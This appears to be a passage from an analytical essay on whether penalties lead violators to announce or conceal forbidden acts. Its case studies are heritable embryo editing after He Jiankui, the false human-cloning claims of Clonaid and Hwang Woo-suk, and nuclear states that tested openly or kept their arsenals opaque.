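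The number of possible destinations depends on how clearly countries write their rules. Fortune counts 70 countries where laws or funding restrictions bar embryo editing, which leaves many others with no clear position. South Africa included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 research ethics guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to allow the practice at all.

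### Signs of hiding

The direct evidence that the punishment made people quieter is about voicing opinions. A reporter in Boston, in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, described hearing from scientists who secretly think it is time to relax about embryo editing. Most were too timid to speak publicly, and the reporter thought He Jiankui's fate was no doubt on their minds. That is the reporter's reading of their motives, and keeping an unpopular opinion private is very different from running a secret trial.

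The organisers of the Berkeley conference also mixed openness with discretion. They told the 100 or so attendees not to reveal who else was there, but later put videos of some talks on YouTube. One speaker, the physicist Stephen Hsu, posted a photograph with two people's faces blacked out. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had spent years editing embryos at a university in Oregon, told Undark that the sudden arrival of several start-ups in 2025 did not look like a coincidence to him: "Maybe some people know more than scientists know in academic labs." He offered no evidence of a secret result.

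A recent Chinese case in a neighbouring field, gene editing of patients rather than embryos, shows that a researcher can hide a patient's death. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that was not life-threatening. Her parents had paid more than $800,000 for it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial* (2026), and reportedly did not know all the risks. The lead researcher, the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu, published related work in Nature without mentioning her. The hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority, so some officials knew, but the public did not. Science and the website Retraction Watch uncovered the death in July 2026 from official documents and the parents' account. By November Qiu had lost his job, as CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial,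 leading to scientist's firing* reports.

Publication did not expose the death because Qiu could claim credit for the research without mentioning the patient, whereas He Jiankui could not have left out the babies. But the case does not establish that tougher laws made Qiu secretive, since a researcher has reason to hide a child's death under almost any penalty.

### Why the absence of further births is hard to interpret

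In November 2025 the Journal described the three children from He Jiankui's experiment as the only people known to have been born from edited embryos. No credible claim of another seems to have surfaced by early December 2026. One would expect this whether the new penalties had deterred everyone or somebody had succeeded and kept it secret.

How much we can infer from the silence depends on how quickly such secrets come out. Suppose that a clinic secretly produced an edited child five years ago, and that each year there was a one-in-ten chance of exposure. The chance of the secret lasting this long would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who initially put the chance of such a birth at 50% should still put it at 0.59/(1 + 0.59), or 37%, after five years without news. If the yearly chance of exposure were one in two, the secret would have had only a 3% chance of lasting, and the same person should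 now put the chance of such a birth at about 3%.

The known cases give mixed evidence on whether embryo editing can be kept secret. He Jiankui's secret lasted more than two years, even though dozens of outsiders came to know or suspect it. A clinic that treats one wealthy couple and doesn't seek scientific recognition could tell far fewer people. An edited child would look like any other, and a doctor who came across the altered gene might take it for a natural mutation. But reporters obtained Preventive's correspondence within months of the company's founding, before it had edited an embryo for a pregnancy. Well-funded companies with famous investors probably find it harder to keep such a secret than an obscure clinic does.

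If no more edited babies have been born, criminal penalties may not be the main reason. The procedure is still unreliable. Edited embryos are often mosaics, meaning their cells don't all carry the same edits, so a clinic that tests a few cells can miss a bad edit in the others. Few patients need the procedure. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would involve parents almost certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can have a clinic select an unaffected embryo. The Broad Institute, which licenses the more precise methods known as base editing and prime editing, forbids licensees to use them for human germline modification.

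The evidence therefore does not establish whether harsher sanctions make violators hide work they would otherwise have announced. Imprisoning He Jiankui did not stop public advocacy of embryo editing, but the loudest advocates have worked mostly in the United States, where China's penalties do not threaten them. A proper test would require knowing what Chinese scientists with He's ambitions did after 2019, and they have the most reason to keep that secret.

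### Measures to keep the work visible

In August 2019 the WHO launched the first phase of a registry for clinical trials of human genome editing, covering both heritable edits and treatments for existing patients. It draws on existing trial registries around the world, so it can show only the trials that researchers chose to enter, and someone planning an illegal trial will not usually enter it.

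To address that weakness, the WHO's expert committee recommended in July 2021 that there be a confidential way to report suspected illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe genome editing. Schaefer and colleagues had also proposed such a channel. It still depends on somebody who knows about the experiment and is willing to report it, and on a national authority that will act. The Berkeley conference's confidentiality rule suggests that some people in the field would not be eager to use it.

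A narrow ban also helps keep research public. The Chinese criminal provision and the American rider both target pregnancies, so scientists can lawfully edit embryos in the laboratory and publish the results. In June 2026 Dieter Egli of Columbia University and colleagues posted a paper on base editing in human embryos, which alters DNA without cutting through both strands. Brown (2026), in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, reports that the team targeted genes affecting cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin, and avoided the chromosome damage seen with earlier methods. Publication lets regulators follow such work closely, but it also reduces the research a would-be violator needs to do, leaving them mainly to find a willing clinic.

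Medical journals enforce registration more effectively than the WHO can. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told its members to consider a trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. But refusing to publish can take away a violator's reason to reveal the work, and how much that matters depends on what the violator wants. A scientist who cares only about recognition also loses the motive to do the experiment. A clinic with paying customers may not need a journal. Refusal does the most harm with people who want recognition but would go ahead without it, because they may then do the work in secret.

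He Jiankui registered his trial late, to get his paper considered. If every journal had strictly required registration before the first patient enrolled, a late entry would have been useless to him and he might never have made one. Accepting late entries weakens the incentive to register on time, but it gives people who have already broken the rule a reason to leave a record. Journals could require unregistered trials to register, even late, before considering a manuscript, without promising to publish it. This would work only while violators believed their papers might be accepted.

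## Claims of forbidden feats that were false or could not be checked

An authority that relies on announcements will also hear false ones. In the early 2000s, several people claimed to have cloned a human being or to be about to. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. If the embryo develops to birth, the offspring has the same nuclear DNA as that animal. Britain and Israel prohibited producing a baby this way, but no US federal law clearly did.

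### Clonaid's baby

On 27 December 2002, the French chemist Brigitte Boisselier told reporters in Hollywood, Florida, that the first human clone had been born the day before. Boisselier ran Clonaid, a company affiliated with the Raelian movement, a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth. The baby, nicknamed Eve, was supposedly a copy of her American mother. Boisselier offered no pictures or names, or even a vague location (Associated Press, 2002).

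Clonaid and the Raelians received hours of television coverage and featured in hundreds of newspaper articles within 11 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Claim of Cloned Baby Appears to Be a Hoax* (2003). The movement had a decade-long history of schemes to win media coverage, partly to attract members. In The Seattle Times' *Cloning a copy of previous hoax?* (2003), Alex Boese, who wrote a book about hoaxes, said that most scientific frauds hope not to get caught, whereas the Raelians would benefit even from being exposed because millions of people had now heard of them. They could gain P, the value of publicity in the toy model, without committing the breach, and a penalty for cloning would not deter them if they had cloned nobody.

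Clonaid promised DNA proof by 5 January and let Michael Guillen, a former science editor at ABC News, organise the test. Critics considered Guillen too credulous about pseudoscience, but the plan was sound. Laboratories would compare samples from the mother, the baby, other relatives and unrelated people without knowing which was which. On 6 January, Guillen suspended the project because the scientists had no access to the family.

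Clonaid blamed the lack of a DNA test on a Florida lawyer who had asked a court to appoint a guardian for the baby, saying the parents feared that a test would help the lawyer's case. Wilson reports in *Clonaid chief says Baby Eve alive in Israel* that Boisselier testified on 29 January that Eve was in Israel and that she had seen the child only on videotape. The judge doubted that Eve existed and dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, according to Dawn's *US judge dismisses plea over clone* (2003). Beliefnet's *Cloned baby saga continues in Israel* (2003) quotes an Israeli interior ministry spokeswoman as saying that without a name "there is no way to check". The petition was meant to protect a child who might have been harmed, but it also gave Clonaid a respectable excuse to refuse the test.

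Clonaid's claim was almost certainly false, but the evidence against it is circumstantial and nobody has disproved it. Clonaid reported five pregnancies from ten embryo transfers, a better rate than any fertility clinic's. Advanced Cell Technology, one of the most experienced cloning companies, could not grow a cloned human embryo beyond eight cells, but it had only enough material for 19 attempts, so its failure did not prove that nobody else could succeed. In August 2004, *Human Cloning*, a briefing for Congress, still described Clonaid's claim as "unsubstantiated" (Johnson and Williams, 2004).

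### Antinori and Zavos

The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori had been announcing cloned pregnancies for months before Clonaid's press conference. In April 2002, he said he knew of three, the most advanced in its ninth week. In late November, he said that the oldest was at about eight months and that the birth would come in early January, but no baby appeared then. CBS News' *Doc Says Clone Will Be Born Soon* had already pointed out that, going by his April statement, that pregnancy should have passed nine months in mid-November.

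Antinori's former partner Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility doctor from Kentucky, told a London press conference in January 2004 that he had transferred a cloned embryo into a 35-year-old woman. The next month he said she had not become pregnant, according to BioNews. With no child to test, outsiders could not tell whether the transfer had failed or had never taken place.

That August, Zavos announced that he had made embryos by combining genetic material from dead people with cow eggs, and that a peer-reviewed journal was about to publish the data. Pilcher (2004), in *Zavos clone claims cause journal to ax paper*, reports that the journal listed on Zavos's website withdrew his paper because he had publicised it without permission. The journal's editor also said that the accepted version did not mention cells from dead people. In 2009 Zavos claimed to have transferred 11 cloned embryos into four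 women, again without publishing evidence.

### Hwang Woo-suk's stem cells

The South Korean veterinary scientist Hwang Woo-suk also made false cloning claims, but his country admired the feat he claimed. Hwang wanted to clone human embryos for their stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. In *Science* in 2004, his team at Seoul National University (SNU) reported using 242 eggs to produce one line of stem cells from a cloned embryo. In May 2005 they reported using 185 eggs to produce 11 lines, each genetically matched to a patient so that the patient's immune system should not reject tissue grown from it. The government named him the country's top scientist and gave him bodyguards, and postage stamps commemorated his reported work.

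Ryu Young-joon, a doctor who had written the first draft of the 2004 paper and then left the laboratory, did not believe the second paper, because key researchers had left and Hwang claimed to have overcome the main obstacles in less than a year. According to *Cloning whistle-blower* (Lee, 2014), Ryu kept quiet at first to protect his career, but emailed the broadcaster MBC when he heard that a trial on a paralysed ten-year-old boy was imminent.

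MBC's investigative programme "PD Notebook" received the tip in June 2005 and spent months on it. Its first broadcast, in November, was about a breach that Hwang had concealed while publicising a feat he had not achieved. He had used eggs from his own junior researchers, contrary to international ethical standards. The SNU panel later found that he had accompanied one of the researchers to the hospital, according to Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*.

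The public sided with Hwang. MBC received more than 500,000 angry emails, and other media accused its journalists of threatening witnesses. The network apologised and took the programme off the air (Los Angeles Times, *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*). Anonymous scientists revived the investigation. On 5 December, someone posted on a Korean biologists' message board that photographs in the 2005 paper were duplicates. Two days later, another post criticised the DNA evidence (Heise, *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online*). Hwang's team had published paired graphs of DNA from the patients and from the supposedly cloned cells. Two samples from one person should give peaks in the same places but different background noise, yet in some of these pairs the noise matched too.

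The University of Pittsburgh's *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006), on the conduct of Hwang's American co-author Gerald Schatten, provided the explanation. A former member of the Korean team testified that for eight of the lines he had received pairs of tubes, supposedly one with a patient's cells and one with the cloned cells, but that both tubes in each pair held cells from the same source. The cancer researcher Harold Varmus had warned of this trick when Clonaid was promising a DNA test.

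SNU opened an investigation on 15 December. Eight days later, its panel announced that only two of the 11 lines had existed when the team submitted the paper. By the end of the month, the panel had found that those two came from ordinary IVF embryos. Its final report, on 10 January 2006, concluded that the 2004 results were fabricated too. The cell line from the 2004 paper did not match its supposed donor and had probably come from an egg that began developing without fertilisation. *Science* retracted both papers two days after the report.

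Ryu had to resign from his hospital, lived in hiding with his wife for months and did not find a new job until 2007. Hwang lost his post and eventually received a suspended 18-month sentence for embezzlement and breaking bioethics law.

### Why one claim collapsed and the other never did

The reviewers at *Science* missed the fraud, and the 2004 paper stood for almost two years. Schatten also missed it, although he was in contact with Hwang almost daily. In January 2005 Hwang told him that some of the cells had become contaminated, but Schatten did not realise that the team had too little time to grow and analyse replacements before submitting its 2005 paper in March. The Pittsburgh investigators thought that probably only a few of the 25 authors had read the manuscript before it was submitted.

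Hwang published specific evidence that others could show to be wrong. Anyone could compare the photographs and graphs, former colleagues knew what had happened in the laboratory, and his university could examine the cells and records. Clonaid published nothing to compare, and no institution had access to the alleged child.

A claim about an unnamed child can still be settled if a court has power over the person making it. In 1978 the journalist David Rorvik published a book about a millionaire who had supposedly had himself cloned on an unnamed Pacific island. Within three months, scientists had pointed out flaws in the book's science. A court demanded evidence and ruled in 1981 that the story was "a fraud and a hoax". A ban could empower a regulator to demand evidence from anyone who publicly claims to have broken it. Hoaxers would have to retract their claims or face a penalty for refusing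 the demand, although some real violators might then keep quiet.

### What makes a claim checkable

On 31 December 2002, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, issued guidance on cloning claims. *Human reproductive cloning*, by May, Gardner and Jeffreys, calls for an independent expert to take samples directly from both the clone and the original, with witnesses from a reputable organisation. Two accredited laboratories would then test different DNA markers, 10 to 15 each, and publish their full results. The witnesses matter most because even flawless DNA tests cannot show whether someone swapped the blood samples beforehand.

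Hwang's cloned dog, Snuppy, passed a test that also checked for swapped samples. Oransky's *All Hwang human cloning work fraudulent* describes how American geneticists, working for the journal *Nature*, compared Snuppy with the dog he was supposed to copy. All 16 nuclear DNA markers matched. The DNA in their mitochondria, which comes from the egg, differed in 12 places, as expected if the egg came from another dog. If someone had divided one dog's blood between two tubes, the mitochondrial DNA would have matched. This check would not have worked for Eve if her mother had also supplied the egg, and her test would then have depended on witnesses.

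| Claim | Could outsiders reach the evidence? | Published data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonaid's baby, 2002 | No, the family was unnamed | None | Never settled |
| Antinori's pregnancies, 2002 | No, the women were unnamed | None | No baby appeared |
| Zavos's embryo transfer, 2004 | No, and there was no pregnancy | None | Never settled |
| Hwang's 11 cell lines, 2005 | Yes, his university had access to the cells | Photographs and DNA graphs | Fabricated |
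| Hwang's cloned dog, 2005 | Yes, both dogs were available | Paper in *Nature* | Genuine |

Rivals can also check a claim by trying to repeat the work, if the method is public. If they succeed, they show that the feat is possible, but not that the original claimant achieved it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because cloning takes skill, luck and many eggs.

Naming the subject of an experiment lets outsiders test the claim but exposes that person to publicity. This is one reason no outsider has publicly confirmed the edit in He Jiankui's twins. Some feats can be checked without a human subject. Foreign instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, though some claims about bombs remain disputed, and a computer can check certain AI-generated mathematical proofs, so no one has to trust the developer.

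### What false claims cost

Investigating Clonaid seems to have taken modest resources. American officials looked into its claim, and they had already inspected a Raelian facility in West Virginia in 2001 and obtained a promise not to clone humans in the United States. Such claims were a more persistent burden for scientists. In an open letter after Zavos's 2004 announcement, leading British researchers complained that they had to respond "every time a bogus claim is made", according to CBS News' *Bogus Clone Claims Coverage Chided*.

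Politicians reacted without waiting for proof. Antinori's November claim prompted Germany to renew its call for a worldwide ban, according to DW's *Germany Wants U.N.-Sponsored Ban on Cloning* (2002). After Clonaid's announcement, French president Jacques Chirac urged all countries to support the Franco-German proposal "whatever the truth" of the story, according to Times Higher Education's *Chirac calls for global ban on human cloning* (2003).

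In February 2003 the US House of Representatives voted 241 to 155 to ban human cloning, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million. The bill also covered cloning embryos for research, which does not involve producing babies (Agres, *House passes anti-cloning measure*). Robert Lanza of Advanced Cell Technology had feared that Clonaid would provoke such a response. But VOA's *US Lawmakers Re-Introduce Anti-Cloning Legislation* (2003) describes Clonaid's claim as giving new momentum to a ban that the House had already passed once and the Senate had not acted on. The Senate did not pass the new bill either, and negotiations at the United Nations stalled over whether to prohibit research cloning too. The hoaxes drew attention to a gap in the law but did not get it closed.

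False claims also make true ones harder to believe. Snuppy was a real clone, but after the stem-cell fraud his creators needed outside tests to convince people. The British scientists asked editors to stop giving prominence to would-be cloners who had not produced real evidence. The AP held He Jiankui's story to a similar standard in 2018. That standard would have kept Clonaid out of the news, but it can also delay a warning about a real experiment while doctors are still transferring embryos.

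## Weapons that states announced and weapons they hid

How much a government gains from a forbidden weapon depends partly on who knows about it. A bomb can deter neighbours and make voters proud only if they know it exists. But an ally that officially learns of the bomb may have to impose sanctions. India, Pakistan and North Korea exploded nuclear devices and announced the results, while Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons without admitting it. The Soviet Union promised in 1972 to give up germ weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them.

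### What each state had agreed to

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, though some governments doubt the withdrawal was valid. A 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.

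| Act | What bound the state | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| India's test, 1974 | Promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear supplies peacefully | Disputed |
| India's and Pakistan's tests, 1998 | No treaty against underground tests | No |
| North Korea's test, 2006 | The NPT, if the withdrawal was invalid | Disputed |
| North Korea's five tests, 2009–2017 | UN Security Council resolutions forbidding further tests | Yes |
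| Israel's arsenal | No treaty against possession | No |
| South Africa's arsenal | No treaty against possession until it joined the NPT in 1991, after dismantling the weapons | No |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1975 | The Biological Weapons Convention | Yes |

India and Pakistan defied heavy foreign pressure and expected to be punished, so they faced much the same choice as a rule-breaker between announcing their weapons and hiding them. But because they had never accepted the ban, their openness is weak evidence of how a treaty member would behave.

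### India's demonstration

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who directed the research centre behind the project, later admitted that the device "was a bomb", according to the Nuclear Museum. Prime minister Indira Gandhi had overruled two close advisers who worried about the economic and political consequences. Her reason, according to Ramanna's autobiography as quoted by The Wire, was that "India required such a demonstration".

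American analysts had a good idea of the intended audience for an Indian nuclear test. An August 1972 intelligence estimate, included in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), listed the strongest reasons for a test as international prestige, standing as an Asian power, the effect on India's neighbours, and popularity at home. State Department analysts expected the strategic significance to be "negligible", because India was years away from a credible deterrent against China.

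India called its test "peaceful" for the benefit of foreign suppliers. Canada had provided the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had provided the heavy water to run it. Washington had warned India in 1970 that it could not distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test. Despite the label, Canada withdrew its support, and India lost much of the foreign technical assistance that its civilian programme relied on, according to another collection from the National Security Archive.

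India announced the test only afterwards, and its preparations caught American intelligence by surprise despite several clues. Canadian officials had noticed a blackout in India's plutonium statistics, and an American scientist working in India became suspicious when his hosts kept him away from key people and facilities. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test and correctly named the Thar Desert as the site. Officials discounted the tip because it was not the Japanese foreign ministry's official view. A later American post-mortem found that policymakers had never made the subject a priority.

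India did not test again for 24 years. In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist BJP, which had long demanded nuclear weapons, came to power under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. India announced five explosions in total on 11 and 13 May. Vajpayee said in *Interview with Atal Bihari Vajpayee* (Chawla, 1998) that the tests kept an election promise and that the government did not want to cover them with "a veil of needless ambiguity". He blamed the threat from China and Pakistan in a letter to Bill Clinton, reproduced in *Statements by India* (Acronym Institute, 1998). In parliament, he called nuclear status "India's due, the right of one-sixth of human-kind". A former finance minister accused the government of inventing a threat to prepare for another election.

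India's motives for its 1998 nuclear tests all required publicity, but only after the explosions. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations for a test, and diplomatic pressure had helped stop it. In 1998 India hid its preparations better, and the CIA missed them.

### Pakistan's reply

Pakistan had been able to explode a nuclear device since the end of 1984, according to Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led its uranium enrichment programme. For 14 years it relied on India suspecting that it could. Prime minister Nawaz Sharif called this "existential deterrence", and said that India's tests had destroyed it. On 28 May 1998, Pakistan announced five explosions. "Today we have settled the score with India," Sharif said, according to the Acronym Institute's *Statements by Pakistan* (1998). A sixth explosion followed two days later.

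Sharif also had an audience at home. Parliament of Australia's *The Pakistani nuclear tests* (1999) concludes that security was the main reason for the decision, but also describes overwhelming public demand for a test. Sharif told a journalist that the pressure was "mounting on the government every day, every hour". A Pakistani analyst described the choice as exploding the bomb and preparing "to eat grass", or not exploding it and eating "humble pie". To discourage a test, the United States pointed out that India had just had $865 million in loans postponed, and other countries offered Pakistan aid if it abstained. Sharif refused the incentives.

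In the toy model, India's tests raised P, the value of a public breach, while the sanction S stayed much the same. Pakistan already had the capability, so it could respond within 17 days.

The United States imposed sanctions after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but it did not want to make either country an outcast. Governments that expected the sanctions to be temporary were right. The United States eased them within months and lifted most of what remained in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan.

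### North Korea's repeated announcements

North Korea declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, announced its first test several days in advance, and carried it out on 9 October 2006. It conducted five more tests, one in 2009, one in 2013, two in 2016 and one in 2017. The government addressed these announcements mostly to the United States. In the January 2016 announcement, which the Huffington Post (2016) printed, it described the test as self-defence against American threats, and also told North Koreans that they "can now be even more proud".

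A state that wants to deter a sceptical audience has to keep supplying evidence. North Korea told China to expect a yield of 4 kilotons (equivalent to 4,000 tonnes of TNT) from its 2006 nuclear test, but geologists estimated 0.5 to 0.8 kilotons, according to Physics Today's *What we know about North Korea's nuclear tests* (2009). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that observers generally considered the larger 2009 test unsuccessful as well. From September 2016, North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Institute also began to publish technical descriptions after tests. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* finds that the 2017 description seems consistent with the standard two-stage design of a hydrogen bomb. The description gave enough detail to make North Korea's claim plausible without explaining how to build such a bomb.

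### What seismologists could check

A state cannot hide the shock waves from a sizeable nuclear explosion the way Clonaid could keep its supposed baby out of sight. When North Korea tested in January 2016, more than two dozen foreign monitoring stations detected the event. In the model, q for a large test is close to 1, so a state gains almost nothing by trying to hide the test and loses the publicity. North Korea used its announcement to tell outsiders what it wanted them to believe about an explosion they would have noticed anyway.

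| Test | Announced | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May 1998 | 43-kiloton hydrogen bomb, 12-kiloton fission bomb and a small device | 9 to 16 kilotons in total |
| India, 13 May 1998 | Two devices totalling 0.8 kilotons | No signal |
| Pakistan, 28 May 1998 | 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 kilotons |
| Pakistan, 30 May 1998 | 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |
| North Korea, January 2016 | Hydrogen bomb, no yield given | About 6 kilotons |
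| North Korea, September 2017 | Hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile, no yield given | 148 to 328 kilotons |

The estimates for Pakistan come from a study by Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. Wallace put India's blasts of 11 May at 10 to 15 kilotons. According to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998), another American team, led by Barker, estimated 9 to 16 kilotons and concluded that India had exploded three devices rather than five. India's announcement is the main public evidence for the two tests it claimed on 13 May. Distant instruments can miss small explosions, so the lack of a signal that day does not prove that India invented them.

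India's weapons scientists disputed the low figures. Seismologists estimate a blast's yield Y, in kilotons, from its magnitude m with a formula of the form

m = a + b log Y.

The slope b is about 0.75 to 0.8, but the constant a depends on the rock. Seismic waves lose little energy in old, cold rock, so a modest bomb produces a large signal even far away. For this reason, some American seismologists once estimated Soviet tests at 300 to 500 kilotons when the actual yields were close to the agreed limit of 150.

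Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, argue that the foreign seismologists wrongly applied a constant from a Soviet test site to Indian rock and overlooked interference between the two large devices, which exploded simultaneously a kilometre apart and so produced weaker waves in most directions. Sikka and colleagues avoided the need for a borrowed constant by comparing the 1998 blasts with the 1974 one at the same site. After correcting for interference, they found a difference of 0.5 in magnitude. With b, the slope of magnitude against the logarithm of yield, at about 0.77, the ratio of the yields is 10^(0.5/0.77), or roughly 4.45. They took the 1974 yield to be 12 to 13 kilotons, which makes the 1998 total 53 to 58 kilotons.

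That calculation depends on the figure for 1974, which is also in doubt. The Nuclear Museum gives 8 kilotons. Multiplying that by 4.45 gives about 36 kilotons, well below India's claim but still more than twice the foreign estimates.

In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had led the defence research organisation's work on the tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had failed. In *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009), written with Ashok Parthasarathi, he cites physical evidence from the site. The fission bomb yielded about 25 kilotons by his team's instruments and left a crater 25 metres wide. A 50-kiloton hydrogen bomb should have left a crater almost 70 metres wide, but the hydrogen bomb's shaft survived, along with the winch frame above it. According to Santhanam, the two organisations behind the tests had argued about the result at a meeting in late 1998. The national security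 adviser took a voice vote that included military chiefs with no expertise in measuring yields, and then backed Chidambaram's figure.

Chidambaram, by then the government's principal scientific adviser, told Varadarajan that the doubters had to produce scientific evidence (*‘Fizzle’ claim for thermonuclear test refuted*, 2009). He also cited radioactive isotopes in rock from the site as signs of fusion. Santhanam replied that traces of the same isotopes are also found in ordinary fission reactors, so Chidambaram should publish the amounts. Santhanam's own numbers don't match the foreign ones either, since his estimate for the fission bomb alone exceeds the foreign total for all three devices.

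North Korea's hydrogen-bomb claim of January 2016 met similar doubts. Test-ban monitors measured a magnitude of 4.85, slightly below the 5.1 of the 2013 test, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test*. ABC7 Chicago's *North Korea says it tested H-bomb* reports that South Korea's spy agency told a lawmaker such a small blast might not have been a hydrogen bomb. The blast's size made the claim unlikely but did not refute it, because the United States has tested thermonuclear devices with yields as low as 2.3 kilotons.

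The September 2017 explosion was far larger. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019) puts it at about 250 kilotons, or 16 times the Hiroshima bomb. Most commentators at the time found the hydrogen-bomb claim plausible. But Fedchenko points out that seismic waves show only the size of a blast, and that the largest American bomb to use fission alone yielded about 500 kilotons. Identifying the type of bomb requires radioactive debris, which can stay trapped underground. Outsiders could therefore confirm that these states had tested, but could not confirm the more impressive capability that India and North Korea claimed.

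### Israel's opacity

*Nuclear opacity* means having nuclear weapons while neither testing them openly nor admitting to them. *Opaque nuclear proliferation* (Cohen and Frankel, 1990) characterises it mostly by the absence of tests, admissions, explicit nuclear threats, a published doctrine, open deployment and public debate. The state also isolates the programme from the rest of its government and armed forces. In Avner Cohen's later definition, other states recognise the capability and act accordingly, which distinguishes opacity from ordinary secrecy.

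Since the 1960s, Israel has said that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or publicised did not count as introduced. In July 1969, president Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that the minimum American aim might be to "keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact". Nixon and prime minister Golda Meir discussed the matter alone at the White House on 26 September. No record of their conversation has become public, but other declassified documents suggest that Israel agreed not to test or declare its weapons, and that the United States agreed to stop pressing it to join the NPT and to end American inspectors' visits to its reactor at Dimona.

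In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to London's Sunday Times, and experts who examined his evidence estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him shortly before the newspaper published the story. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Even after the leak, Israel and the United States kept to their bargain, under which Israel did not confirm the arsenal and the United States did not treat it as an official fact.

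A bomb that a state has not announced can still deter an enemy, because the enemy only needs to believe it exists. A government that thinks there is a 95% chance of losing its capital in retaliation is hardly more willing to attack than one that is certain of it. Many governments already suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons when Egypt and Syria attacked its forces in 1973. That war is poor evidence about whether the weapons deterred an attempt to destroy Israel, because Egypt and Syria attacked mainly to recover territory Israel had occupied in 1967.

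Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons spares several governments from having to react. An American president who publicly acknowledged the weapons would face demands to punish an ally or explain why the rules did not apply to it. Arab leaders would come under pressure to build their own bombs, much as Sharif came under pressure to respond to India's tests. American law encourages this discretion by attaching penalties to particular events. Clinton (1998), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting the Detonation of a Nuclear Device by Pakistan*, triggered sanctions with a formal finding that the country had "detonated a nuclear explosive device", under a provision that did not cover merely having one.

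Pakistan had also benefited from American officials' reluctance to acknowledge a weapons program. A 1985 law allowed American aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so through 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan, but stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. A violator's announcement is most useful to an authority that wants to enforce the ban, because one that would rather not know about violations may reward silence.

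According to the Federation of American Scientists, Cohen thinks opacity gave Israel the benefits of deterrence without the drawbacks of disclosure, but he considers the policy obsolete. An article in American Affairs suggests that Japan or South Korea might adopt the same policy if they ever sought nuclear weapons, because an open programme would strain their alliances with the United States.

Weapons designers are less sure that an arsenal works if it hasn't been tested, so even a secret test is useful to them. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite watching for nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce such a flash. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Other government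 scientists disagreed. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. If so, Israel had broken the 1963 treaty, and Carter, who had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt, would have had to consider sanctions. He therefore had a political interest in a harmless explanation, but that does not show that the panel was wrong. Nobody has ever claimed responsibility for a test.

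### South Africa's late confession

In the late 1970s, South Africa planned how it might reveal its nuclear weapons. While it was safe from attack, it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet or Cuban forces threatened it, diplomats would privately tell Western governments about the weapons, hoping they would intervene. If that failed, South Africa would announce the weapons publicly or test one.

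South Africa's government never moved beyond its initial silence about its nuclear weapons. It had prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert, but a Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977, and foreign pressure led the government to abandon the test. It still built six bombs, which used highly enriched uranium in a simple design that did not need testing. American intelligence failed to penetrate the programme, according to the National Security Archive (2006).

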